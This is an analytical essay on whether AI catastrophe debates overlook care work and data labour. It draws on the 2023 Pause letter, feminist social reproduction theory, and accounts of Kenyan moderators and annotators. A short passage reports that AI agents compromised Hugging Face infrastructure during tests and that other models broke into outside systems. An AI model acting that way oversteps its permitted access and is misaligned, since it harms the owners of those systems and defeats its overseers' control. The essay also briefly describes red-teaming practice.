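# Do AI risk debates neglect present labour and care? The critics' case and the replies

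## What the dispute is about and how it began

The AI risk debate is the public, academic and policy discussion of catastrophe from advanced AI, whether because people lose control of such systems or because somebody uses them to kill on a large scale. Feminist, labour-focused and materialist critics say that the debate dwells on a future disaster and passes over work on which AI and society already depend: care, housework, the labelling of training data, insecure jobs of many kinds. Women do much of that work. (A materialist critique, in this setting, explains ideas about AI by the labour, resources and ownership behind them.)

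On 30 May 2023 several hundred researchers, executives and public figures signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. For comparison, *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), an AFP report in Geo News, describes people in southern India who film themselves doing household chores. In Chennai, Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, 25, slices mangoes with a smartphone strapped to her head. She films her housework for Objectways, whose clients use such footage to train robots, and earns a little over two dollars for an hour of video. She told the reporter that nobody else would pay her that much for doing housework. At one of the company's studios, Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate, folds towels in a fake apartment. She records around 90 clips a day of about four minutes each, or about six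 hours of footage.

Neither woman appears in the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which was hardly long enough to include them. The two sides disagree about whether the wider debate has neglected people in the women's position, and whether talk of extinction is part of the reason.

### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligent system whose owners tell it to make as many paper clips as possible. In the writer Mark O'Connell's retelling in The Irish Times, the system could turn all available matter, including people, into paper clips and factories to make them. A dictatorship that used AI to make its own overthrow permanently impossible would also fit the definition, even if humanity survived.

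Present harms are the damage that AI systems, or the making of them, already do to people. Before a model can learn to write an autopsy report, workers have to sort and annotate thousands of crime-scene photographs. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told AFP that this meant looking at dead bodies for whole days without mental health support (*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, Dawn, 2025). Present harms also extend well beyond labour. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography first, and someone can care a great deal about those without ever thinking about who labelled the data.

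Social reproduction is the feminist term for the paid and unpaid work that keeps people alive and able to work, such as child-rearing, cooking, nursing and teaching. Care work, a large part of social reproduction, means looking after children, the sick, the old and others who depend on help. A home aide may be paid to wash and feed a man after his stroke, while his daughter does the same work unpaid at the weekend. Feeding someone is always social reproduction, but it is care work only if that person depends on help.

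Precarious labour is work with insecure hours, pay or legal status and little protection. Dawn reports that Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, works for five labelling platforms at once and earns between five and 25 US cents a task. She does data work, which is the human labelling, rating, moderation and correction of the material developers use to train and check AI systems. According to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, many data workers have short-term or "micro" contracts and no written terms, and long chains of subcontractors put them beyond the reach of national labour law. GIZ also describes software that monitors keystrokes, errors and output in real time. This is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time, score, pay or discipline workers.

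Problems of labour and care often affect the same people. Joan Kinyua, a former data labeller who now campaigns for Kenyan data workers, describes in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) people who work eighteen hours a day and still have no medical cover for their children. One man she met moves his family out of a poor district whenever he has a labelling job and back when it ends, so his contracts also determine where his children grow up.

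### Distraction and omission

Critics often conflate two complaints. One, the distraction claim, is that attention to catastrophe reduces the attention or resources given to present harms. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, argued in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

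The omission claim is that the risk debate leaves labour and care out of its account of what is at risk, whether or not it draws attention away from them. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Darling, I don't have a dream job. I don't dream of labour* describes a workshop in Nairobi where the organisers asked people to picture ideal AI safety and what it would require, and also presented a study of data workers' conditions. The thought behind such an exercise is that an idea of safety that leaves out data workers is incomplete, even if talk of extinction has never taken press coverage away from them.

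The claims of distraction and omission need different evidence. Distraction is a causal claim, so testing it means estimating how much coverage, money and parliamentary time would have gone to working conditions if nobody had talked about extinction. Counts of news stories and grants over time help with this, as do experiments in which people read about extinction and then report how much they worry about bias or jobs. Omission is a claim about content, which can be checked by reading scenarios, research agendas and policy proposals to see whether they discuss workers. An experiment that found no fall in concern would weaken the distraction claim but would not affect the omission claim. The distraction claim could also be true where the omission claim is false, for example if a foundation often mentioned care workers but still spent money that would otherwise have reached them.

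Like the debate about extinction, the debate about AI and jobs has been criticised for overlooking workers. Before India's AI summit in 2026, Niti Aayog, the Indian government's think-tank, complained that discussion of AI and work concentrates on white-collar professionals and pays little or no attention to the country's 490 million informal workers, such as cobblers and sewer cleaners, Geo News reports.

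### The letter and the statement of 2023

The dispute took its current form with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 and usually called the Pause letter. The institute, a think-tank concerned with extreme technological risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The institute wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including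 those of the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

The letter presents the dangers as questions about machine-made propaganda, nonhuman minds that might replace us and loss of control of civilisation. Another question is about labour: "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" This covers only the possible future loss of every job. The letter does not mention the people who label or filter training data, or people's care for one another.

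In January 2023, Perrigo had reported in *TIME* on the outsourced workers who filtered toxic material out of ChatGPT (*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*). Their employer, Sama, disputed parts of the account. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid workers in Kenia to filter toxic content*, Sama said they handled 70 text passages per nine-hour shift, not up to 250 as workers had said, and earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax.

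The first footnote of the Pause letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily M. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four rejected the letter. In their reply of 31 March, which Gebru's research institute published as DAIR (2023), they wrote that it is dangerous to "distract ourselves" with a fantasised utopia or apocalypse. They also objected that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms, listing worker exploitation and data theft first. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The four blamed longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and wanted a say for gig workers and for people left with post-traumatic stress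 by filtering AI outputs. Their charge that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms is too strong, since it did ask for watermarks on synthetic media, as they acknowledged, and did object to leaving decisions about AI to unelected tech leaders. The charge is accurate about exploited workers.

In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed that AI's impact on labour is one of the main risks, but faulted the open letter for focusing on a speculative version of it. In their view, AI tools will mostly shift power from workers to a few companies. Their examples were artists who weren't paid for pictures used in image generators and workers paid less than two dollars an hour to filter content. They added that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources"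 from pressing problems, but offered no measurement to support this claim of distraction.

The institute published its answer on the same day as the statement from Gebru and her co-authors. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff listed "adverse impact on labor" among harms that already deserve work, pointed to their support for measures such as the EU AI Act, and said that the challenges "are not mutually exclusive". This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that one cannot care about both present harms and future risks, but it leaves open whether attention had in practice moved from one to the other. The institute also addressed labour's present troubles in a supplement that had no signatories, unlike the letter itself.

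The laboratories did not pause. The Statement on AI Risk followed at the end of May, and this time the heads of three of them signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisers had anticipated the objection. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that their preamble referred to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and explained that they had kept the statement short because people found the most severe risks hard to raise. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address harms that people already feel. It named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, but not working conditions.

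Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger was some way off, as the three supposed most of them did, harms already under way should come first. The three also warned that the executives were proposing rules that would entrench their own power. Others call this danger regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain.

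### The return of the dispute in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the danger looked less distant. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents, during cybersecurity tests, had got onto the internet and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month Anthropic reported three cases in which its own models had broken into outside systems. In September Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the companies might not be able to control what they were building. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that on 12 September Amodei, who in 2023 had seen little sense in slowing down, called for slower progress at the frontier whenever safeguards lag, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him. These events weaken the second half of the 2023 dilemma, which assumed that the signatories themselves expected a long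 wait. The first half still has some force, because Amodei and Altman proposed to slow development, not stop it. A week after Amodei's essay, O'Connell restated the older suspicion in The Irish Times. He granted that AI poses real threats, including attempts to make biological weapons, but argued that apocalyptic talk feeds the hype that attracts investment to an industry built on "extracted and uncompensated labour".

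The criticism now takes three main forms. Feminists who start from social reproduction argue that AI, like every other industry, depends on care that nobody counts, and that any account of humanity's survival that omits this care is missing something basic. Labour critics say that AI is already endangering data workers and people whose shifts and pay are set by software. A more political argument is that talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI, and comes most easily to people unaffected by AI's present harms.

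Some defenders of the risk debate argue that a catastrophe that killed everyone, including carers and data workers, would be worse than any present harm. Others say that concern about catastrophe does not reduce concern about present harms. Still others trace both problems to the same causes, such as companies racing each other under weak oversight, and expect some of the same remedies to work for both.

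## The argument from social reproduction: AI depends on care that is not counted

Feminists first made the argument about care about fifty years before the Pause letter. They were writing about factory work and housework, and asked why women who worked all day at home did not count as workers. Writers on AI have since applied their answer to engineers, data workers and smart speakers.

### From the wage to the kitchen

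The theory starts from a gap in Marx. *Capital Volume One* says that workers sell their labour power, meaning "those mental and physical capabilities existing in a human being" that they use to make things. Marx valued labour power like any other commodity, by the working time needed to produce it, which he took to be the time needed to produce the goods a worker lives on. Food and fuel are used up daily, but clothes and furniture last longer, so he averaged them to get a daily requirement. In his example, the goods for one day take six hours to produce, or half a working day. This corresponds to a price of three shillings, which is therefore the value of a day's labour power. The goods must also support the worker's children, who will replace him when he dies.

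The formula includes flour and coal, but not the hours somebody spends baking, lighting the stove and minding the children. Marx knew that capital needs a living working class, but he wrote that the capitalist could safely leave its upkeep to "the labourer's instincts of self-preservation and of propagation". This overlooks the housework, such as laundry, that the upkeep requires.

Dalla Costa (1972), in *Women and the Subversion of the Community*, argued that the housewife's work fills this gap. (Mariarosa Dalla Costa alone signed the essay, but the Power of Women Collective explained in a 1975 foreword to Dalla Costa and James's *The power of women and the subversion of the community* that she and Selma James had written it together.) Before capitalism, she argued, the home was central to farming and craft production, and women, children and old people had some power there because the family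 needed their labour. Then production moved to the factory, which paid a wage to some people and nothing to the rest. The housewife went on bearing, raising and looking after workers, but nobody saw her part in production, because the only visible product of her labour was the worker himself. An employer who paid one wage in effect got the labour of two people. In Marx's formula, if workers had to buy every cooked meal, clean shirt and hour of child-minding, the list of necessary goods would be longer and the wage would have to be higher.

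Dalla Costa accepted that household machines could shorten the cooking and washing. But she argued that nobody cared how long a housewife's work took, because nobody paid her by the hour. She also wrote that "the machine doesn't exist that makes and minds children". She thought a housewife's day never ended because she was isolated, and that more appliances would not change this.

In 1972 feminists from Italy, England and the United States met in Padua and declared housework a critical ground of class struggle. After the meeting Silvia Federici, an Italian living in New York, founded the city's Wages for Housework group, according to *Every Woman Is a Working Woman*, an article in Boston Review. Her pamphlet *Wages against Housework* (1975) opens with "They say it is love. We say it is unwaged work." Anyone paid a wage, however low, is recognisably a worker and can bargain over hours and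 conditions. Because housework is unwaged, it looks like part of a woman's nature, and a woman who complains about it looks like a nag.

Federici counted soothing a husband who came home defeated from the assembly line as housework, and she thought women's paid jobs extended the same role. She asked whether a secretary who brought her boss coffee and listened to his marital problems was doing her job or a personal favour. The demand for wages was meant mainly to make this work visible so that women could start refusing it, and less to get them paid for continuing it. In *Counter Planning from the Kitchen*, Cox and Federici also attacked the left for treating people without wages or advanced technology as politically backward. They rejected the view that housewives could catch up only by taking factory jobs, which they thought would just mean more work.

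Later theorists extended the argument beyond the housewife. Hoang Minh (2026), in *From Machinery to Social Reproduction*, credits Leopoldina Fortunati, Federici, Tithi Bhattacharya and Camille Barbagallo with showing that unpaid work maintains the conditions that allow anyone to do a job. Bhattacharya, who edited the collection *Social Reproduction Theory*, has praised Dalla Costa for connecting unpaid labour at home to paid work, and for linking the habit of treating women's work as natural to the habit of treating nature as capital.

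The philosopher Nancy Fraser developed a similar connection into a theory of crisis. In *The AI Fix?*, an essay in the journal Spectre, Martineau and Durand Folco (2023) draw on her idea that production for profit rests on nature, political power and social reproduction, which are not usually counted as part of the economy. On Fraser's account, capitalism "parasitizes" these supports and so threatens to destroy them. An employer that keeps parents at work until eight in the evening gets more out of them this year, but leaves them less time to raise the people it will want to hire in twenty years. Federici mainly objected that the arrangement is unjust. Fraser adds that it may not last, which brings the theory closer to the concerns of people who worry about catastrophe.

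### How the argument reaches AI

Applied to AI, the argument begins with the fact that someone raised the people who build it and someone looks after them. University of Washington's *The Gendered Geographies of AI Labor* (2026) examines the "Silicon Valley wife", a figure of fun who seems peripheral to technology. In the households of people who do high-intensity AI work, someone organises meals, child care, visas, school places, moves between cities and the care of ageing parents. This allows an engineer to work very long days and look like a lone genius. The point is hard to dispute, but it is not specific to AI, since it also applies to surgeons, bankers and everyone else with a demanding job.

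Much of this care is unpaid, and when companies pay for the skills it requires, they tend to pay little. BehanBox's *India's AI Boom Runs on Women's Unpaid Care and Cognitive Labour* (2026) describes data work that demands attention, judgement and emotional endurance but passes for routine entry-level IT. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Annotating with care, for care* gives the example of Zhang Na, a data worker in a rural county who now checks for traffic rules and construction zones whenever she walks down a street, because a wrong label could send somebody on to an impassable road. It also points out that people traditionally regard such patience and attention to detail as feminine, and undervalue them. Cases like hers show that the work takes skill, but they cannot show how much of the low pay comes from its association with women and how much from a large supply of workers with few other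 jobs open to them.

The third part of the argument, which is more specific to AI, is that companies can now draw on the household without employing anyone in it. Martineau and Durand Folco describe a Samsung refrigerator with cameras inside and a bed that tracks heart rate, breathing and sound. They argue that casual talk at home is especially valuable to developers of speech recognition because it is spontaneous. Hoang Minh claims more generally that companies capture care, communication and emotional exchange as data without recognising any of it as labour. According to the Turkish news site bianet, Fortunati was among the thinkers who asked in 2026 why AI had seized the sphere of social reproduction.

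These writers underestimate how hard it is to say whether such captured activity is labour. Sriramyachandra is plainly working when she films her housework in Chennai, because a company pays her for it. A family that argues over dinner near a smart speaker would have argued anyway. A company may profit from the recording, and perhaps it should ask the family's permission or share the money, but it does not follow that the family was working. Federici's secretary differs from the family because her boss can fire her if she stops listening. The claim that AI companies take useful material from home life without paying for it is fairly secure. But calling all of this material unpaid labour stretches the word a long way, and tends to make it harder to tell who needs better wages and who needs better privacy law.

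### The smart home and the missing hours

Martineau and Durand Folco fit these examples into a history of capitalism. They argue that investment moved towards technology after the 2008 crash, and a new stage began in which firms make money by extracting data and predicting behaviour. They call the force behind this stage algorithmic capital. They fault Fraser for leaving technology out of her theory. They also criticise Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* for discussing capitalists and users but not workers.

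They see two tendencies in the home. The first is that companies sell household work back to people in small pieces, through platforms such as Care.com for babysitters and TaskRabbit for odd jobs, where workers have low pay and little protection. These platforms largely extend what was happening before. The second tendency, which they consider new, is the extraction of data from the home. It also changes what people buy, since a refrigerator keeps collecting information for its maker long after the sale. They concede that most of this happens in middle-class and rich households in the Global North.

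Martineau and Durand Folco are less sure whether the devices save anybody time. A refrigerator that tracks the milk and orders the shopping takes away one worry, but somebody has to program it. They imagine a home assistant that adds to the chores, another that supervises a hired cleaner, and a third that reduces the work but also reduces privacy. They do not measure how often each happens. Their evidence on care robots is somewhat better. They cite James Wright's ethnography of elder care in Japan, where robots brought new maintenance tasks and loss of human contact, and where old people refused to do what a robot asked unless a human was there too. Martineau and Durand Folco still accept that a machine that can detect a fall could be very useful to carers.

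A calculation with invented numbers shows why the unpaid hours matter. Suppose a home-care company looks after 20 old people. It gives each of them a device that watches for falls and issues reminders about pills, and it cuts paid visits by five hours a week per household, or 100 hours in total. In each household, a relative now spends three more hours a week charging the device, dealing with false alarms and sitting with a parent who won't follow its reminders. That adds 60 unpaid hours. The company records a saving of 100 hours, but the saving is only 40 when everyone's time is counted. If each relative had to spend six extra hours instead of three, the total time spent on care would rise by 20 hours a week, and the company would still record a saving of 100.

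The same accounts can also omit a gain. If a better device spared each relative three hours and left the paid visits unchanged, the company would record no saving, although the relatives would do 60 fewer hours of work in total. So the failure to count unpaid work does not by itself prove that automation makes life harder at home. Proving that requires evidence about actual households.

Some of the evidence supports the critics. *Archiving Labour Reconceptualisations* (2025), an article in the journal Feminist Encounters, reviews work on smart homes and reports that they save very little time, because they mostly automate small jobs such as adjusting lights or locking doors. Extra consumption and "shadow work", the unpaid effort of using and maintaining the products, often offset the time they do save. This is some reason to expect that the hours a company records overstate the real saving,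 but not that the gap is as large as 60 hours in every 100.

### The surrogate effect

In their 2019 book *Surrogate Humanity*, Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora attributed people's neglect of this work to a "surrogate effect". People believe that a technology performs on its own, as if by magic, tasks that normally need human skill. The technology stands in for the worker in their minds, while human workers still do part of the job out of sight. Someone who orders dish soap through a smart speaker hears a pleasant voice and later finds a parcel at the door, but warehouse workers and delivery drivers did most of the work in between.

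Atanasoski, who chairs a department of women, gender and sexuality studies at the University of Maryland, returned to the idea in her 2026 interview with bianet. She said the jobs people most want to automate include cleaning, driving, elder care and customer service, which they consider dull and uncreative. She disagrees, arguing that cooking and childcare need creativity and that robots have great trouble loading dishes. In her view, these jobs have low status because women, people of colour and workers from the Global South have historically done them. She compared the smart home to old estates with hidden passages for the servants, who had to be available at any moment but otherwise invisible.

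Care robots are the obvious test of her argument. bianet introduces the interview with the example of robots sold to nursing homes while nurses are losing their jobs. If the surrogate effect occurs there, a manager who sees a robot chatting to residents may conclude that it has replaced a nurse, when it has replaced only the chatting. The remaining staff would still have to do the lifting and washing, and would have to look after the robot too. The manager would have misunderstood the job and treated the nurses unjustly. This is a prediction about particular nursing homes, and a home where falls and workloads both went down after the robots arrived would be evidence against it.

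Atanasoski also spoke about AI models that offer emotional support, which people now use for friendship and personal assistance, and even as "wearable moms". She sees this as a new source of profit in social reproduction, but does not attribute it only to pressure on people's time. She and her co-author Nassim Parvin argue that such products also reaffirm conventional ideas about home, privacy and intimacy. Martineau and Durand Folco report that Amazon patented a way for Alexa to detect anger in a user's voice and respond with a soothing tone or an apology. Federici said husbands expected much the same of their wives. Martineau and Durand Folco suggest that the machine may absorb some of the anger that would otherwise fall on a person, or that it may accustom the household to shouting at whoever does the housework.

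This argument leads fairly directly to a practical proposal. In *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines*, Banerjee wants consumers and policymakers to demand that anyone who claims a machine is autonomous also disclose the human labour and environmental damage behind it.

Disclosure would correct the mistaken belief that AI systems are autonomous in the sense of making themselves, but autonomy can also mean acting without supervision. A system may depend on thousands of people for its training and upkeep and still act unsupervised once it is running. A great deal of human work went into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and this did not make the attack less real, just as a soldier is no less dangerous because somebody once fed and raised him. Critics who expose the labour behind AI therefore have a good answer to people who think that machines make themselves, but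 they have not answered people who fear what the machines might do.

### Disagreements among feminists

Feminists have long disagreed about whether technology could lighten this work. *Archiving Labour Reconceptualisations* contrasts Angela Davis, who hoped it could, with James, Dalla Costa, Federici and Maria Mies, who thought it harmful or at least inadequate. Writing in the early 1980s, Davis called housework exhausting and uncreative, and imagined well-paid teams going from home to home with advanced cleaning machines. She expected this only under socialism, and wanted women to take jobs outside the home first, because people can organise more easily in a workplace.

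In *Promethean Labors and Domestic Realism*, Hester (2017) argues that feminists have become too modest in their ambitions. Helen Hester helped develop xenofeminism, which welcomes technology and treats every part of human life, including pregnancy, as open to redesign. She blames the modesty on what she calls domestic realism, in which people find it almost impossible to imagine life organised around anything but small, separate homes, each with its own housework. Earlier reformers, by contrast, designed houses without kitchens around a shared cooking centre, and between 1919 and 1934 the socialist council of Vienna built workers' housing with laundries, kindergartens and clinics. Hester does not expect gadgets alone to liberate anyone. She follows Shulamith Firestone, who wanted machines to do most of the chores, but in households of twelve to fifteen people who would also share the shopping.

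Hester criticises both Davis and Federici for taking the private home as given. Her criticism of Federici seems too harsh. The 1975 pamphlet rejects state-run housework because it would let the state decide how people should live, but Federici had no objection to people organising their own day care or communal meals and billing the state. Hester is also closer to Dalla Costa than the usual division suggests, since both regard the isolated household as the main obstacle. In the invented example above, 20 relatives each wait for one alarm. If the families shared a building, one person could be on duty for all 20, and the same device might save far more time.

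A more serious objection concerns race. Dalla Costa began from the assumption that "all women are housewives", including those with jobs, and Federici repeated the claim. Critics replied that this treated the situation of white housewives as that of all women. Atanasoski cites Davis, who objected that white women complained that housework was unpaid, but Black women in the United States had often done it for pay after emancipation, as servants in other people's homes, and then gone home to do their own. Atanasoski estimates that Latinx, Asian, Black and immigrant women still do 50 to 60 per cent of paid domestic work in the country. Hester adds that people of colour were largely shut out of the ideal of a family with a wage-earning husband and a wife at home.

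The Wages for Housework writers had some defence. Dalla Costa wrote that she was concentrating on working-class women, and on Italy in particular. Federici later described American welfare mothers' campaign for a guaranteed income, which Black women led, as a demand that the state pay them for raising children. Davis disagreed, arguing that women on welfare had rarely asked for payment for keeping house and that in the long run they wanted jobs and affordable child care.

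The objection leaves intact the claim that companies depend on care, but it changes how one should apply that claim to AI. An engineer's long day may depend on a wife's unpaid work or a nanny's low wages, and the two women may want opposite things, since the wife gains if the nanny's wages stay low. If the relatives in the example hired a cleaner to cover their 60 extra hours, a critic who looked only for unpaid work would think the problem had gone away.

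### From dependence to a fault in the risk debate

Even if the critics are right that AI depends on care that nobody counts, the AI risk debate is at fault for leaving care out only if care bears on the questions the debate is about. The scientists who built nuclear weapons also depended on people who cooked for them and brought up their children, but an arms treaty is no worse for omitting that work.

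Existential risk includes the loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, and nobody can judge such a loss without some idea of what a good future contains. Many people would consider looking after one another an important part of it. Participants in the debate who treat care only as one more task for machines could therefore miss a loss of the kind they are supposed to notice. This is a reasonable point about futures in which humanity survives, but it has less force against a warning about extinction, which would end all care.

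Fraser's theory suggests that if companies wear out the people and households they rely on, a society may cope badly with a shock, including one caused by AI. The idea is plausible, but Martineau and Durand Folco, who use her theory, do not test it.

Care is most concretely connected to AI risk through safety work. Developers rely on people to label data and check what models produce, and Zhang Na's attentiveness matters because her mistakes could put someone in danger. The checks may be worse if the people doing them are exhausted, which gives anyone worried about catastrophe a reason to care, whatever they think of feminism. This supports a narrow version of the omission claim, about the workers on whom safety checks depend, but does not extend easily to the engineer's spouse.

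Hester makes a different point, about who can take part in politics. She was writing about left-wing enthusiasts for technology, not about AI risk. One of them, the philosopher Ray Brassier, had declared that "a species whose only concern is its own perpetuation does not deserve to exist". Hester answered that indifference to survival comes more easily when one thinks about the species than when particular vulnerable people depend on one's work. Existential-risk researchers want humanity to survive, but they also think at the level of the species, so her warning could apply to them. People with children or sick parents to look after have less time for conferences and campaigns, so a debate can overlook their concerns without anyone intending it.

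Hardly any of the writers who apply social reproduction theory to AI accuse the risk debate of neglecting care. Hoang Minh criticises digital capitalism. Martineau and Durand Folco never mention the argument over extinction, and instead criticise critical theorists of social reproduction, who they think have paid too little attention to algorithms. *Thinking beyond Bias* (2024) traces the AI industry's effect on gendered labour to the ownership of capital, and asks the people who develop these systems to take some political responsibility for it. In *A Material Lens to Investigate the Gendered Impact of the AI Industry*, Mohla, Bagh and Guha argue that research on biased AI has concentrated on prejudice in the systems, when the industry's main effect on gender is material. Bias is one of the present harms that opponents of the risk debate most often want to discuss instead of extinction,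 so on their account both sides have overlooked the same labour.

Atanasoski comes closest to taking the further step. She and Vora use "technoliberalism" to mean the belief that automation threatens all of humanity alike, and she objects that proposals such as robot taxes and a universal basic income can crowd out discussion of who is more exposed. Her description fits the Pause letter's question about automating away "all the jobs" well, but it fits a warning about extinction less well, since extinction would affect everyone. Her objection is stronger for lesser disasters and for the years before any disaster, when some people would lose their work or their carers long before others did.

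Gebru and her co-authors attacked the risk debate directly, but their complaint about exploited workers did not depend on a theory of the household. A data worker has an employer, a contract of some sort and a rate of pay, and critics can compare all three with what the companies say about them.

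## The labour argument: data workers and workers managed by software

Labour critics can usually name the people they think AI has harmed, the firms those people worked for and the law they think the firms broke. The strongest version of their argument is that AI companies and their contractors already injure workers, by showing them traumatic material without proper support, by paying them too little to live on, or by letting software dock their wages. The critics say that contracts and prices explain most of these injuries, and that courts, unions and labour inspectors have long experience of similar cases. In other industries, safety includes the workforce. Nuclear regulators, for example, limit plant staff's exposure to radiation as well as the chance of a meltdown. On this view, people who discuss AI safety and leave out data workers misunderstand safety, as a nuclear engineer who ignored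 plant staff would.

The nuclear comparison also limits the argument. Someone can spend a whole career working on meltdowns without wronging the plant's staff, provided that someone else is limiting the staff's exposure to radiation. So the critics have to show that the harms to workers are serious and that nobody is dealing with them properly. Even then, they would have shown that AI safety should include data workers, but not how much attention catastrophe deserves.

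### How data work enters a model

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives the fullest account of the stages. It is by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Developers take much of their training text from the web, including social media, where moderators have already removed some of the violent and hateful posts. Annotators then label, filter and organise what is left.

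Next, workers teach the model how to answer. In supervised fine-tuning, they write good replies to sample questions, and developers train the model to imitate those replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they compare several replies and mark the best one. Developers usually train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the original model until the second one scores its replies highly. A rater who hurriedly prefers a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one therefore pushes the model, very slightly, towards fluent wrong answers in general.

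Workers also test models by trying to provoke them into false or harmful output, which the industry calls red-teaming. A former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform said that testers worked in two-hour slots and earned nothing if they had not made the model fail by the end. This is only one person's account, but such a rule would give testers a reason to look for easy failures and abandon the hard search that a fairly robust model needs. That would weaken a standard way to check whether a model is dangerous.

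Some people do work that is presented as the output of AI. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who annotated pornography for eight hours a day and then began a second job as the human behind AI sex bots. An algorithm assigned his personas. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, stopped working for AI companies, and is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found people doing newer tasks, selling selfies, pictures of their identity documents and footage of their homes, often without knowing who the buyer was.

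The sociologist Antonio Casilli interviewed click workers from 30 countries for a book and found that most data labellers are between 18 and 30, live in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025), an AFP investigation that Dawn also published, reports that pay varied enormously between two subsidiaries of Scale AI. Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay or computer coding, while Remotasks paid around one US cent for tasks that could take hours.

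The companies that build the models rarely employ the data workers. Silva's report for the Dutch research centre SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, draws on media reports, union statements and company publications. She found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work, 18 of which supply Amazon. Outsourcing companies such as Sama typically employ or contract workers to serve a client. Crowdwork platforms treat workers as independent contractors, paid by the task and only if the client accepts the result. Silva's list is probably incomplete, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

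### The Kenyan cases

The best-known lawsuits arose from social media moderation. From 2019 to 2023 Sama, which also filtered text for ChatGPT, removed violent and hateful posts from Facebook for Meta. Daniel Motaung, a South African who did this work in Nairobi, sued in 2022. He alleged poor conditions, irregular pay and dismissal for trying to form a union. About 185 of his former colleagues sued separately in March 2023, after Sama laid them off. They said a blacklist then kept them out of the same jobs at Majorel, the next contractor, and they sought compensation for low pay and damage to their mental health.

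Meta answered that it had no activities in Kenya and did not employ the moderators directly. In September 2024, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*, the Court of Appeal ruled that the company could face trial there anyway. The same judges rejected a lower court's order that would have suspended the sackings and kept the moderators on salary until the case ended.

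The moderators' case against Meta has not ended. The main development reported in allAfrica's *Kenya* in April 2026 was procedural, although the headline was about the court backing the moderators. A Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, had to appear for cross-examination about an affidavit. One of the petitioners said they were receiving no mental health care and most of them were getting worse. The case was back in court on 19 October 2026. The claims of human trafficking, forced labour and union-busting are still allegations, as Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) makes clear.

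Facebook would have needed moderators even without chatbots, so not all the harm in these cases comes from AI. The cases matter to the argument mainly because they concern who is responsible for contract workers. If a Kenyan court can hold Meta responsible for how a contractor's moderators are treated, the same reasoning would probably apply to workers a contractor hires to train an AI model.

Arends (2026) reports in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that Sama also did that kind of work for Meta. A woman she calls Grace worked on Meta's AI products from ten at night until six in the morning. Grace said that Meta's tracking system recorded everything from her productivity to her bathroom breaks. After more than a decade with the company, she earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month before tax, or roughly $1.33 an hour if she worked five such shifts a week.

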